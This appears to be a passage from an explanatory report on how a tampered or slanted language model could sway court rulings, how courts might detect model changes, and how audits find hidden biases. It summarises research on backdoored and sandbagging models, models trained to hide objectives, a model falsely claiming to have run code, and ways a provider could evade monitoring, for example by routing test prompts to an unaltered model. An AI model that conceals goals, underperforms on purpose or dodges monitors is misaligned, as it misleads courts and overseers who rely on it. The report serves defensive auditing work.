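The number of judges also matters. A trial judge usually decides alone, so changing that judge's mind can change the ruling. On a panel of three, changing one judge's mind alters the result only if the other two disagree. Split decisions are a minority of appeals but not rare. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, whose experiment used only split decisions of moderate length, estimate that about 13,000 federal appeals since 1950 would have suited it.

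An appeal gives other judges a chance to correct a mistake. It works best against readings that are clearly wrong, and a careful tamperer would avoid those. If a clause has two reasonable readings, the appeals court may agree with the trial judge. Its judges may also consult the same model and get the same slanted answer. An appeal also costs money, so many losing parties never bring one.

Lawyers on the other side can rebut a slanted reading if they know about it, but they won't know about it when a judge privately asks a chatbot after the briefs are in. A judge who gives the model both sides' briefs may get a more balanced answer, since skilled advocacy can sway a model and could pull it away from its slant. But not every party can afford skilled advocacy, and The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports researchers' warning that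 AI in courts could deepen inequality in access to justice.

Judges usually have to explain their decisions, and writing out the reasons can expose a weak argument. That check is weaker if the model writes the reasons too. Nielsen and colleagues cite Liu and Li (2024), who found that judges at a court in Shenzhen, China, reached a decision first and then had a language model justify it. A slanted model has less chance to change a result the judge has already chosen, but the judge also loses the chance to discover, while writing, that the decision is hard to defend.

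Few people outside a case may read the court's reasons closely. About 86% of federal appeals court decisions in 2024 were unpublished, according to a figure Nielsen and colleagues quote. Unpublished decisions generally don't bind later courts, which limits how far a slanted reading can spread, but a published decision can spread it to judges who have never used the model.

### How many results could a small tilt change?

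Suppose an insurer's standard clause has two reasonable readings, and an honest model gives the insurer's reading half of the time. Someone tampers with the model so that it gives that reading 60% of the time. In 10% of consultations, then, the judge gets a different answer from the one an honest model would have given. Suppose that 20% of the judges who get a different answer come to a different view of the clause, and that half of those changes alter the result. The chance that tampering changes the result of a case in which the judge consults the model is:

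0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.01, or 1%

The table compares this with more cautious and more pessimistic assumptions. All the percentages are illustrative, and the share of judges who change their view is the hardest to estimate.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations in which tampering changes the answer | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Judges who change their view after getting a different answer | 5% | 20% | 50% |
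| Changed views that alter the result | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| **Results changed per 10,000 consultations** | **5** | **100** | **1,200** |

Under the middle estimate, a party with one case would gain little from tampering. Raising the chance of winning $1 million by one percentage point is worth $10,000, before counting the risk of getting caught. An insurer that uses the clause in thousands of policies could gain much more. If judges consulted the model in 10,000 disputes worth an average of $50,000, the middle estimate would mean 100 changed results, worth $5 million. The low estimate would be worth $250,000 and the high one $60 million.

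A small bias in a model's answers is serious because it is repeated in every court that uses the model. A biased law clerk affects one judge's cases, and different judges' mistakes may partly cancel out, but a biased model would push all those courts in the same direction.

The Pakistani experiment gives a sense of how many cases one altered sentence in JudgeGPT's hidden system prompt could affect, although nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the model. The participating judges each decided an average of 115 cases a month, so the 1,197 with both the tool and the specific training would decide about 138,000. If they asked the model about a disputed point in one case in 100, the middle assumptions would imply about 14 changed results a month.

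### Is a model safe as one source among several?

Newsom proposed that judges use models alongside dictionaries and other aids. On that view, a slanted model does little harm, because the judge will notice if it contradicts everything else. If the other sources leave a judge 80% confident in one reading, and the model can move that confidence by five points at most, the judge will reach the same decision whatever the model's answer is.

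But the same five points can reverse the decision if the other sources leave the judge at 52%. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will turn to models mostly in close cases like this. Newsom had spent hours on the trampoline question before he turned to ChatGPT. Nielsen and colleagues compare this tendency with a well-known 1984 theory by the economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein that close disputes are more likely to reach a judgment because the parties settle the clear ones.

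Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this prediction on judges, but they cite two studies of other people that support it. Child protection workers relied more on an algorithm when they were unsure about a family, and in a laboratory experiment, people planning trips were more likely to turn to AI when uncertain. The Pakistani results suggest that training can change this habit. Judges trained specifically to use JudgeGPT asked fewer open-ended legal questions and used it more for tasks such as improving their text.

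Consulting several models is a weaker safeguard than consulting several kinds of source, because two models that agree on a hard question don't give a judge two independent opinions. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, pairs of models agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of answers, but each model agreed with the real court on only 46% to 54%. The models may have agreed with each other because their training was similar or because the summaries favoured one side.

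If judges rely on models most in hard cases, average figures will understate the risk. Suppose judges consult a tampered model in 1,000 cases. The tampering changes nothing in 900 easy cases, but the high assumptions from the table apply in the other 100, so it changes 12 results. Averaging each assumption over all 1,000 cases gives 3%, 5% and 8%. Multiplying those together and by 1,000 gives about 0.1 changed results, roughly a hundredth of the actual number. The survey of federal judges found that few use AI to inform their decisions, but it didn't measure how close those decisions were.

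## Could a court detect that a deployed model had been changed?

A court could easily detect many changes to a model by testing it, as long as someone had recorded how it behaved before. Working out whether a change was tampering is much harder, because companies update their models often and the tests flag routine updates as well as deliberate slants. The tests are least likely to catch a change that affects only one court, case or topic, which is the kind a careful tamperer would prefer.

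### Asking the same question on two dates

The simplest method is to put a legal question to the model many times, do the same at a later date, and compare the answers. This takes a lot of answers because an unaltered model's replies vary too. ChatGPT said yes to the trampoline question 68 times out of 100 when Lee and Egbert tested it, so suppose that 68% is its true rate. A court would then need roughly this many answers on each date:

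n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the shares of yes answers before and after the change. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the court an 80% chance of noticing a real shift.

| Change in the share of yes answers | Answers needed on each date |
|---|---|
| 68% to 78% | About 305 |
| 68% to 58% | About 362 |
| 68% to 73% | About 1,300 |
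| 68% to 63% | About 1,415 |

Detecting a fall takes more answers than detecting a rise because the replies vary most when the model is close to evenly split. At the GPT-4.1 API prices used earlier, 724 answers of 300 tokens each would cost about $3. A clerk typing the question into a chat window once a minute would need six hours on each date.

Testing more questions creates more false alarms. A court that tracked 20 questions this way would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing had changed. A stricter threshold would bring that chance down to 5%, but detecting the fall to 58% would then take about 690 answers per question on each date. Repeating the test every week also creates more false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring with a running score that triggers an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Raising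 the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection of a real change.

To detect a general lean, such as one towards insurers, the court could ask about each of 37 clauses ten times and count how often the pooled answers favour the insurer. Detecting a ten-point shift on every clause would take about as many answers in total as detecting a ten-point shift on one. But a change to a single clause would move the pooled average too little to notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from safety testing, where a single overall score would have missed a change because the change was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour.

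The two-date method has worked on a commercial model, though not with legal questions. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Facchini sent the same 216 prompts, 25 times each, to nominally the same dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later. The extra money the model gave to founders from elite universities fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. Across nine such comparisons taken together, the pattern changed by more than chance would explain.

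Facchini could not identify the cause. The 2025 records also lack the version name that OpenAI's server returned, so the earlier model can be identified only from the code that sent the requests. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, varied about as much within a single session as over the following five weeks. A court that collects its baseline in one session could therefore underestimate how much the model normally varies.

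### Reading the probabilities behind a single token

A yes or no reveals little about how close the model came to answering differently. Log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens, reveal much more, and some APIs return them. Chauvin and colleagues built a test on them that works as follows:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and ask for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. APIs that support this return between 5 and 20 of them.
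2. Repeat the request several times on each date. The numbers fluctuate even if the model is the same, because the host processes many users' requests together and spreads them over different machines.
3. Average each token's log probability for each date. If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest value in that response, since the missing value can't be higher.
4. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignoring its sign, and average these differences over all the tokens.
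5. Mix the responses from both dates together, split them at random into two groups and calculate the same distance. Do this many times.

The distance in step 4 is:

S = (1/k) × Σ |a<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>|

Here k is the number of tokens, and a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are the averages for token i on the two dates. Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 on the first date and −0.6, −1.3 and −3.3 on the second. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so S is 0.2. Step 5 is a permutation test. If only 1% of the random splits give a distance of at least 0.2, chance is a poor explanation for the observed distance.

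The method can use the letter "x", which is unrelated to law or to whatever someone might have changed, because training usually alters all of a model's weights slightly. New training on one subject therefore also changes the probabilities on others.

Chauvin and colleagues tried the test on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random comparison of the original with an altered version gets a higher score than a random comparison of the original with itself. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

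| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing, which compares longer texts | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probabilities is their low price. Monitoring with them costs 14 cents a year per endpoint (a model as one provider hosts it), so a university or a bar association could monitor every model that courts use.

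All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. After 256 training steps on one model, LoRA had changed the model about 250 times less than ordinary fine-tuning had. A change that small might not slant any answers, so this weakness may matter less than it seems. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA with a learning rate 100 times higher, and a different test detected the change during the first pass through 500 training examples.

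The hourly monitoring of 189 commercial endpoints found 37 likely changes on 29 of them. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the changes, though users might expect these models to stay the same because anyone can download the original. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change. But to avoid false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues counted only large, abrupt shifts, so they could have missed a slight one. They asked several providers about the earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

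Most services don't allow this test. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there. A judge using ChatGPT or a finished legal product sees only text, not log probabilities.

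### Testing a service that returns only text

Model equality testing compares two collections of text. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) gave models the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages and collected about ten continuations of each from two sources. The test counts how often two continuations have the same token in the same position. If continuations from different sources match less often than continuations from the same source, the sources probably differ.

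With that many samples, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting that someone had compressed or watermarked a model. Gao and colleagues then compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published and found that 11 differed. Each comparison cost less than $1.

A newer method gets more information from much less text. It uses prompts for which the model's two likeliest next tokens are almost tied, which Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call border inputs. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of token. If the first token's score exceeds the second's by d, and no other token comes close, the model picks the first with probability:

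1 / (1 + e<sup>−d/T</sup>)

Suppose a small change to the weights moves d, the difference between the logits of two possible replies, from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature T of 1, the probability of the favored reply rises only from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting that would take a very large number of answers. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to more than 99.99%. A model that used to give each reply about half the time would now almost always give the same one, so a handful of queries would be enough to reveal the change.

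The researchers looked for border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produced different replies. They recorded 50 replies to each as a baseline, and later compared three new replies to each of five prompts with that baseline. The method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. When they checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days, eight showed lasting changes. The host's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, which redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

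A monitor of this kind can also detect changes quickly. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a test in which the experimenters altered a model they were hosting while a separate program checked it every hour. The program detected four of the five kinds of change at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect the fifth, a small reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

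For open-weight models, a court's expert can compare the service with a trusted copy. The rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues takes one answer per prompt from the service and 100 from the copy, then ranks the service's answer among the 100 by how predictable its wording is according to the copy. If the two models are the same, the ranks over many prompts should spread evenly from lowest to highest. The test reliably caught hidden system prompts that instructed a model to ignore its safety rules, but it mostly missed mild compression of the model. No one outside the companies has a trusted copy of Claude or of the GPT models behind ChatGPT, so a court's expert can't use this test on them.

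### Tests for resellers that swap models

Several newer tests are meant to catch companies that sell access to one model but secretly supply a cheaper one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a model on obscure numbers that it gives consistently but sometimes gets wrong in its own way. The test caught all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense for a reseller and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of an unchanged model. Checking GPT-6 Astra cost $0.67.

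This test is designed to ignore ordinary differences in how a company sets up a model. In 30 trials of the same model with various role instructions, temperatures and added documents, it raised no alarms, while model equality testing raised 29. Ignoring these differences suits a buyer who wants to know whether a reseller is cheating, but a court might prefer a test that detects them. A system prompt instruction to read exclusions narrowly is also a difference in setup, so this test would probably miss it.

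*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses even simpler questions, asking a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. An audit asks five such questions 50 times each and costs between 0.3 and 5 cents for the models priced. For some models, even minor changes to the settings triggered an alarm.

A reseller might also swap the model for only some requests. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write, which requires a copy of that model's weights. When another model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the swap in 13 of 16 settings. It had no chance in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the advertised model running on its developer's own platform. When another company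 hosted that same release, the test detected it 69% of the time.

These experiments mostly replaced one model with another, which is a much larger change than slightly biasing a model's answers on one legal question. A high detection rate for substitution doesn't mean the same tests would detect tampering that leaves the rest of the model almost unchanged.

### What would an alarm tell a court?

A court can learn from an alarm that the model's output has changed, and roughly when, but not whether the company retrained the model, edited the system prompt or moved to new hardware. The cause could also be a fault. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model.

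Routine changes are common enough that most alarms would not be caused by tampering. The 189 monitored endpoints averaged 0.86 likely changes each per year, or about a 1.7% chance in any given week. Suppose a judge thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that somebody would alter the model in the week before a particular hearing, and that the test would certainly catch it. An alarm that week would raise the chance of tampering to only about 6%. An alarm is stronger evidence of tampering when the model rarely changes than when the company updates it every month.

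The date is still useful because an investigator can ask the company for that week's records. If someone recorded the model's answers to a set of legal questions before the change, the investigator could also repeat the questions and see which answers differ. If answers about arbitration clauses had shifted in the company's favour while answers about boundary disputes had stayed the same, a hardware change would be an unlikely explanation.

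A company that wanted to hide a slant could include it in a scheduled release, when people expect the model to behave differently and an alarm would surprise no one. Change detection is therefore most useful between announced updates, when the company says the model is staying the same. It would be more likely to catch an insider who alters a running model than an owner who controls the release schedule.

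A test can also raise no alarm when the model has been changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which tested resellers' claims about the models they sold, warns that passing an equality test doesn't certify honest service, because the test covers only the prompts in it. A small sample can miss a real change too. A test with 80% power to detect a ten-point shift would miss one such shift in five.

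### Losing the baseline

All these tests compare the model with its own earlier behaviour or with a trusted copy. A party that becomes suspicious after losing a case can't go back and collect a baseline from a closed model. The case file might hold one saved answer, but that is almost useless as a baseline. If the saved answer is yes and the model now answers yes only 30% of the time, an unchanged model would still have given that answer three times in ten.

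Even a good baseline can become useless when a company withdraws the model. Of the four models Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. Google and Mistral had shut theirs down, and the host of a DeepSeek model had withdrawn it from the service used for the test. The companies' documents, which the companies could edit, promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes. In both cases where the promise could be checked, the company gave less notice than it had promised.

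A provider may also serve a different model under the same name. From October 8, 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google documented the switch, but a court product that still used the old name would have received answers from the new model without any change to its own software.

Consumer products give users even less control over the version. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. beSpacific's *Shifting Sands, A Cautionary Tale* uses the retirement to warn courts that they don't control the models underneath their tools. A New York judge using the free version of ChatGPT can't insist on last month's model. If Lexis' Best Fit setting picked a different company's model, it could look as if a model had been changed when none had.

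Open-weight models largely avoid this problem because anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can produce a new baseline years later, with as many answers as the test requires. The copy doesn't include the vendor's system prompt or the documents the product retrieved, so those need separate records.

### Changes confined to one court or topic

A test on unrelated prompts can detect some narrow changes but not others. This depends mainly on whether the tamperer altered the weights for everyone or added a step that runs only in certain conversations. The table applies the evidence above to each kind of change.

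| Change | Would a test on unrelated prompts register it? |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on one legal topic | Often, if the training is strong enough |
| A new sentence in every user's system prompt | Probably, if the test goes through the same product |
| A new sentence for one court's account | Only if the test uses that account |
| A different prompt or model for questions that name one company | No |
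| A filter that removes one precedent | No |
| A lower search ranking for one case | No |

The best evidence on fine-tuning comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained a small Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code and then tested it on Wikipedia passages. After one pass through the examples, their test had a better than even chance of detecting the change. Training on code had affected the model's behavior on Wikipedia text, which suggests that the effects of full fine-tuning are hard to confine to one subject.

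Testing with a one-letter prompt could help detect backdoors, which are otherwise very hard to find by asking questions. Training a model to favour one company whenever that company's name appears would still change the weights, so the test might show that the model had changed even if nobody guessed the name.

The models in these fine-tuning experiments had at most about 9 billion weights, and nobody was trying to hide the change. A tamperer could also train the model to keep its old answers on every other subject, which might make the change much harder to detect. None of these experiments tested that.

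A test for changes to a court's model should use the same product, account type and settings as the court. An expert who tests Claude through Anthropic's own API learns nothing about the instructions that Thomson Reuters adds in CoCounsel's judicial setting. Different reasoning settings can also mislead. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that a few hundred tokens of reasoning could hide most of a change that was visible with reasoning turned off.

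Changes that affect only some questions are harder to detect. If a slant applied to one in 1,000 of a court's questions, a random sample of 200 past questions would have only an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and a single answer would not prove that the model had been changed. The tester would have to guess the topic and ask about it hundreds of times. A company could also recognise an odd prompt such as "x", or the same question arriving 300 times, and send it to the unaltered model. Zhu and colleagues sent ordinary user questions once each, partly to avoid this, but they did not test their method against someone who knew how it worked.

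If a change affected only one court's account, the court could compare the answers it gets with those from another account. The court and someone outside it would each ask the same question about 360 times, using the same product and settings. A ten-point difference would probably show up, and the court wouldn't need a baseline from an earlier month. An ordinary update that reached both accounts at once couldn't explain the difference, but a company testing a new version on some of its customers could produce one innocently. Fang and colleagues list the user's account among the things a dishonest reseller might use to decide which model answers, but they did not test it.

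## Could an audit find a bias that was there before the court began using the model?

An audit is a planned search for hidden or unwanted behaviour in a model. Audits have found many biases that researchers planted, but they tend to work best when the auditors have the training data or can retrain the model. A court usually has neither the data nor the means to retrain. It can still easily test for favouritism towards a named company by swapping the parties' names, though a model that passes could still be biased in other ways.

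### Why is this harder than detecting a change?

A test for change over time compares a model's current answers with its saved earlier ones. If the company trained a slant into the model before the court began using it, both sets of answers contain the slant and the test finds nothing. To detect the slant, the auditor needs to compare the model with something other than its own earlier answers.

An auditor can compare a model's answer to a factual question with the right answer, but many legal questions don't have an agreed one. GPT-4's answers leaned towards calling the trampoline job landscaping and Gemini 1.5's leaned against it, but neither result is evidence that anyone altered the model. If an auditor found that a model usually interprets exclusions in the insurer's favour, they would have to decide how often an unbiased model should do so before they could call the pattern a bias.

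The auditor also doesn't know where to look, since the bias could concern a single company, clause or doctrine. Researchers test how well audits work by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people or AI agents to find it without telling them what it is.

### How often do blind audits succeed?

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model. Three could examine its weights and training data, while the fourth could only question it.

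In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave a team at the UK AI Security Institute five models and asked which were deliberately underperforming on tests. The team spent 160 person-hours questioning the models and studying their internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also train them.

In the largest benchmark, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is scepticism about AI regulation in conversations about specific legislation, which is close to a slant that an AI company might want.

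Anthropic tested its own audit process in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The company trained three models to sabotage it, but not to hide the sabotage, and mixed them with two harmless ones.

| Exercise | What the auditors could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Weights and training data | All three teams found the objective |
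| Marks and colleagues | Questions only | The one team failed |
| Taylor and colleagues | Questions and internal activity | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues | The same, plus training the models | 2 of 5 classified correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | Behaviour found in 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat, plus many raw text fragments for the model to continue | Behaviour found in 58.0% of runs |
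| Treutlein and colleagues | A person working with an AI auditing agent | 3 of 3 saboteurs caught, no false alarms |

The first exercise suggests that access matters a great deal, but with only four teams it can't show whether the weights or the training data helped more. In AuditBench, a view of the model's internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on models trained more strongly not to confess. Sometimes it helped much more. With chat alone, the agent found one version of the bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable topics raised that to 8, though two tools that only changed how the agent prompted the model reached 15.

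The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found it in 51.3% of runs when the model had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents and had weaker training in concealment. That fell to 22.2% when the model had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training in concealment. A company that slanted its model through lawyers' example answers would probably produce a model more like the second kind.

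These success rates may overstate what an auditor could do for a court. Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour to find, and the agent got ten guesses, whereas a party in a lawsuit would have to make one accusation and support it. But the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model more than a year old, and a stronger one might do better. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether results from planted behaviours carry over to ones that arise naturally.

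An audit can also wrongly flag a harmless model. In the first phase at the UK institute, the auditors flagged all three harmless models as underperforming and missed one of the two that were. The other team had added odd habits to the harmless models to mislead the auditors. Training a model on a single correct answer restored every underperforming model to full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless ones as well. This method also needs a correct answer to train on, which a disputed clause doesn't have.

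Lamerton and Roger found that outside questioning rarely revealed a narrow hidden loyalty, even when the auditors knew whom the model served. That knowledge did help a little, which gives a court a small advantage, since it knows who the parties are.

### What can an auditor learn by training the model?

Three methods published since July 2026 use further training to expose a hidden behaviour. The one closest to a court's concern looks for a brand preference. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave small models a hidden bias towards Fanta, which appeared when someone asked about drinks and almost never otherwise. They then trained a small add-on to make a clean copy of the original model imitate the biased one. The add-on was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly copied the strongest and most consistent one, the bias.

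The imitation revealed its preference much more readily than the suspect model did. An auditing agent told to look for preferences found the one for Fanta in 33% of sessions with the suspect model and in all sessions with the imitation. For a hidden preference for owls, the rate rose from 37% to 70%. A second agent did less well with the imitation, finding the Fanta preference in 67% of sessions and the owl preference in 30%. However, the auditor needs the clean original, and for a commercial model only the company has it.

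The second method doesn't need a clean copy, but it does need a guess. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, write blatant examples of the behaviour they suspect and train the model on them, while allowing only a small fraction of the trainable numbers to change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. They measure this with a ratio:

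R = (strength of the behaviour after limited training) / (strength after full training)

The method was tested on Qwen3.6, a Chinese open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run computer code when it hasn't. With 5% of the numbers free to change, R was 0.64 for that behaviour and 0 for two others that the model isn't known to have. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were built on, using examples that only resembled the hidden behaviour.

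An auditor could adapt this method to law by training a model separately on opinions that blatantly favour one insurer and on opinions that favour a rival, then comparing the two ratios. Nobody has tried this, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models through an API. The researchers suggest adapting those services for audits, though the companies would still control them.

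For the third method, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained a second model to imitate AuditBench models' answers to everyday questions. When asked directly, the imitations revealed the hidden behaviour in 65% of answers on average, compared with 22% for the originals. Training seems to have passed on the behaviour more readily than the tendency to hide it. The gain largely disappeared when the second model had different pretraining from the model being audited, so here too the auditor needs an earlier version of the company's own model.

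### Could a backdoor be impossible to find?

In theory, an audit could find such a bias in some kinds of model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The firm hides a backdoor in the classifier, then sells applicants a small change to their applications, such as different final digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

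Call the honestly trained classifier *h* and the altered one *g*. Someone with a secret key can take any input *x* and compute a nearly identical *x′* for which *g*(*x′*) is the opposite of *g*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell *g* from *h*. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two levels of access:

- An auditor who can only query the model can't find even one input on which *g* and *h* differ. This works for any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist.
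- An auditor who has the weights and the training data still can't tell which model is which. They prove this only for two simple training methods. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

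AI systems cast doubt on assumptions of this kind in the autumn of 2026, but these three have not been broken. Digital signatures depend on functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify 'Master Problem' Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) explains that nobody has proved any exist. Google and Mozilla announced on December 3 that they would move away from P-256, a widely used cryptographic standard, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. The theorem needs only one secure signature scheme, so it would still hold if P-256 were broken.

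Anthropic published a quantum algorithm on November 30 that lowered its confidence in lattices with a special structure. The backdoor proof doesn't rely on that structure. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its other new papers raised its confidence in lattices without the structure. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a co-author of the backdoor theorem, called the attack "very, very theoretical" in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

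*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that no fast algorithm is known for small planted cliques. In November, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) proposed new encryption that relies on the problem being hard. The theorem does not assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI systems refuted in October.

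The theorem's scope limits its relevance to courts more than its assumptions do. It covers classifiers, and the version in which even an auditor with access to the weights can't find the backdoor doesn't cover the methods used to produce Claude or ChatGPT. The backdoor also responds only to an input that someone has altered with the key. A litigant would have to file specially worded text, and a clerk would have to enter it into the model unchanged. A general bias in favour of one party would appear in answers to ordinary questions, so the theorem doesn't show that it would be undetectable.

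Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a further limit that does apply to language models. If a backdoor enters a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples, the model has to learn the rule for recognising the trigger from those examples. An auditor with the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can learn the same rule. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. But the auditor may be unable to get such examples, and the proof doesn't cover an owner who writes a backdoor directly into the weights.

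### How would a test with swapped names work?

Suppose a party suspects that a model favours company A. An expert writes 400 short contract disputes between A and a similar company, B, in which either could plausibly be the buyer or the seller. The model decides each dispute twice, in separate conversations, with only the two names swapped the second time.

A model that looks only at the facts should pick the same role both times, for example the seller. Suppose it does so in 360 pairs. In the other 40, the same company wins whichever role it has, and that company is A in 28 pairs and B in 12. A sign test sets aside the 360 and calculates how often 40 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly:

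p = 2 × [C(40, 28) + C(40, 29) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.017

C(40, 28) is the number of ways to choose 28 of the 40 pairs, and the 2 at the front allows for a split in either direction. If the names made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 60 tests.

The test compares the model's answers to two versions of the same dispute, so auditors don't need to know the right answer or have an earlier version of the model. They can also account for random variation. With an unaltered model, A will sometimes win both versions by chance, but B should do so about as often.

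The 800 answers would cost about $3 at the API prices used earlier, so most of the expense is in writing good disputes. The expert should invent them, because the outcome of a real case may be in a model's training data. The expert can't swap the parties' roles in insurance cases, since a homeowner doesn't insure an insurance company, but could replace the insurer's name with a rival's.

A test of this size would miss many small biases. With 40 informative pairs, a split must be at least 27 to 13 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If A's true share of such pairs were 70%, the test would detect the bias about 70% of the time. If the share were 60%, the test would detect the bias only about 20% of the time, and the expert would need nearly 2,000 disputes to raise the chance of detection to 80%.

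A significant result shows that the name affects the model's answer, but not why. Swapping two spouses' first names changed GPT-4's reading of a prenuptial agreement, though nobody had planted that bias. The model may also have been trained on a lot of news about one company's lawsuits and little about the other's. Repeating the test with invented companies and with others of similar size and reputation would show whether A's advantage is unusual. Lamerton and Roger used the same kind of control when they replaced the true politician's name with those of other politicians.

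### What if someone tests many companies?

An expert who tests 50 companies with no suspicion about any of them will probably find a "biased" result somewhere. If the model favours nobody and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives a p-value of 0.017 or lower is:

1 − (1 − 0.017)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.58

A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.1% for 50 companies. A split of 28 to 12 would no longer meet the threshold, and the expert would need at least 31 to 9. The expert could also use one set of disputes to pick a suspect and a fresh set to test it.

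Neither correction works if the court doesn't know how many tests were run. A party could try different rivals, sets of disputes and models, then file only the result that helps its case. The judge could prevent this by having both sides agree on the companies, the disputes and the threshold before anyone runs the test.

### Which biases would the test miss?

An audit that swaps the parties' names can't reveal a bias towards a legal doctrine. If a company trained its model to read arbitration clauses in favour of whoever drafted them, the drafter would win under either name, and the model would pass. But the bias would help any company that uses standard contracts, including the one that trained the model.

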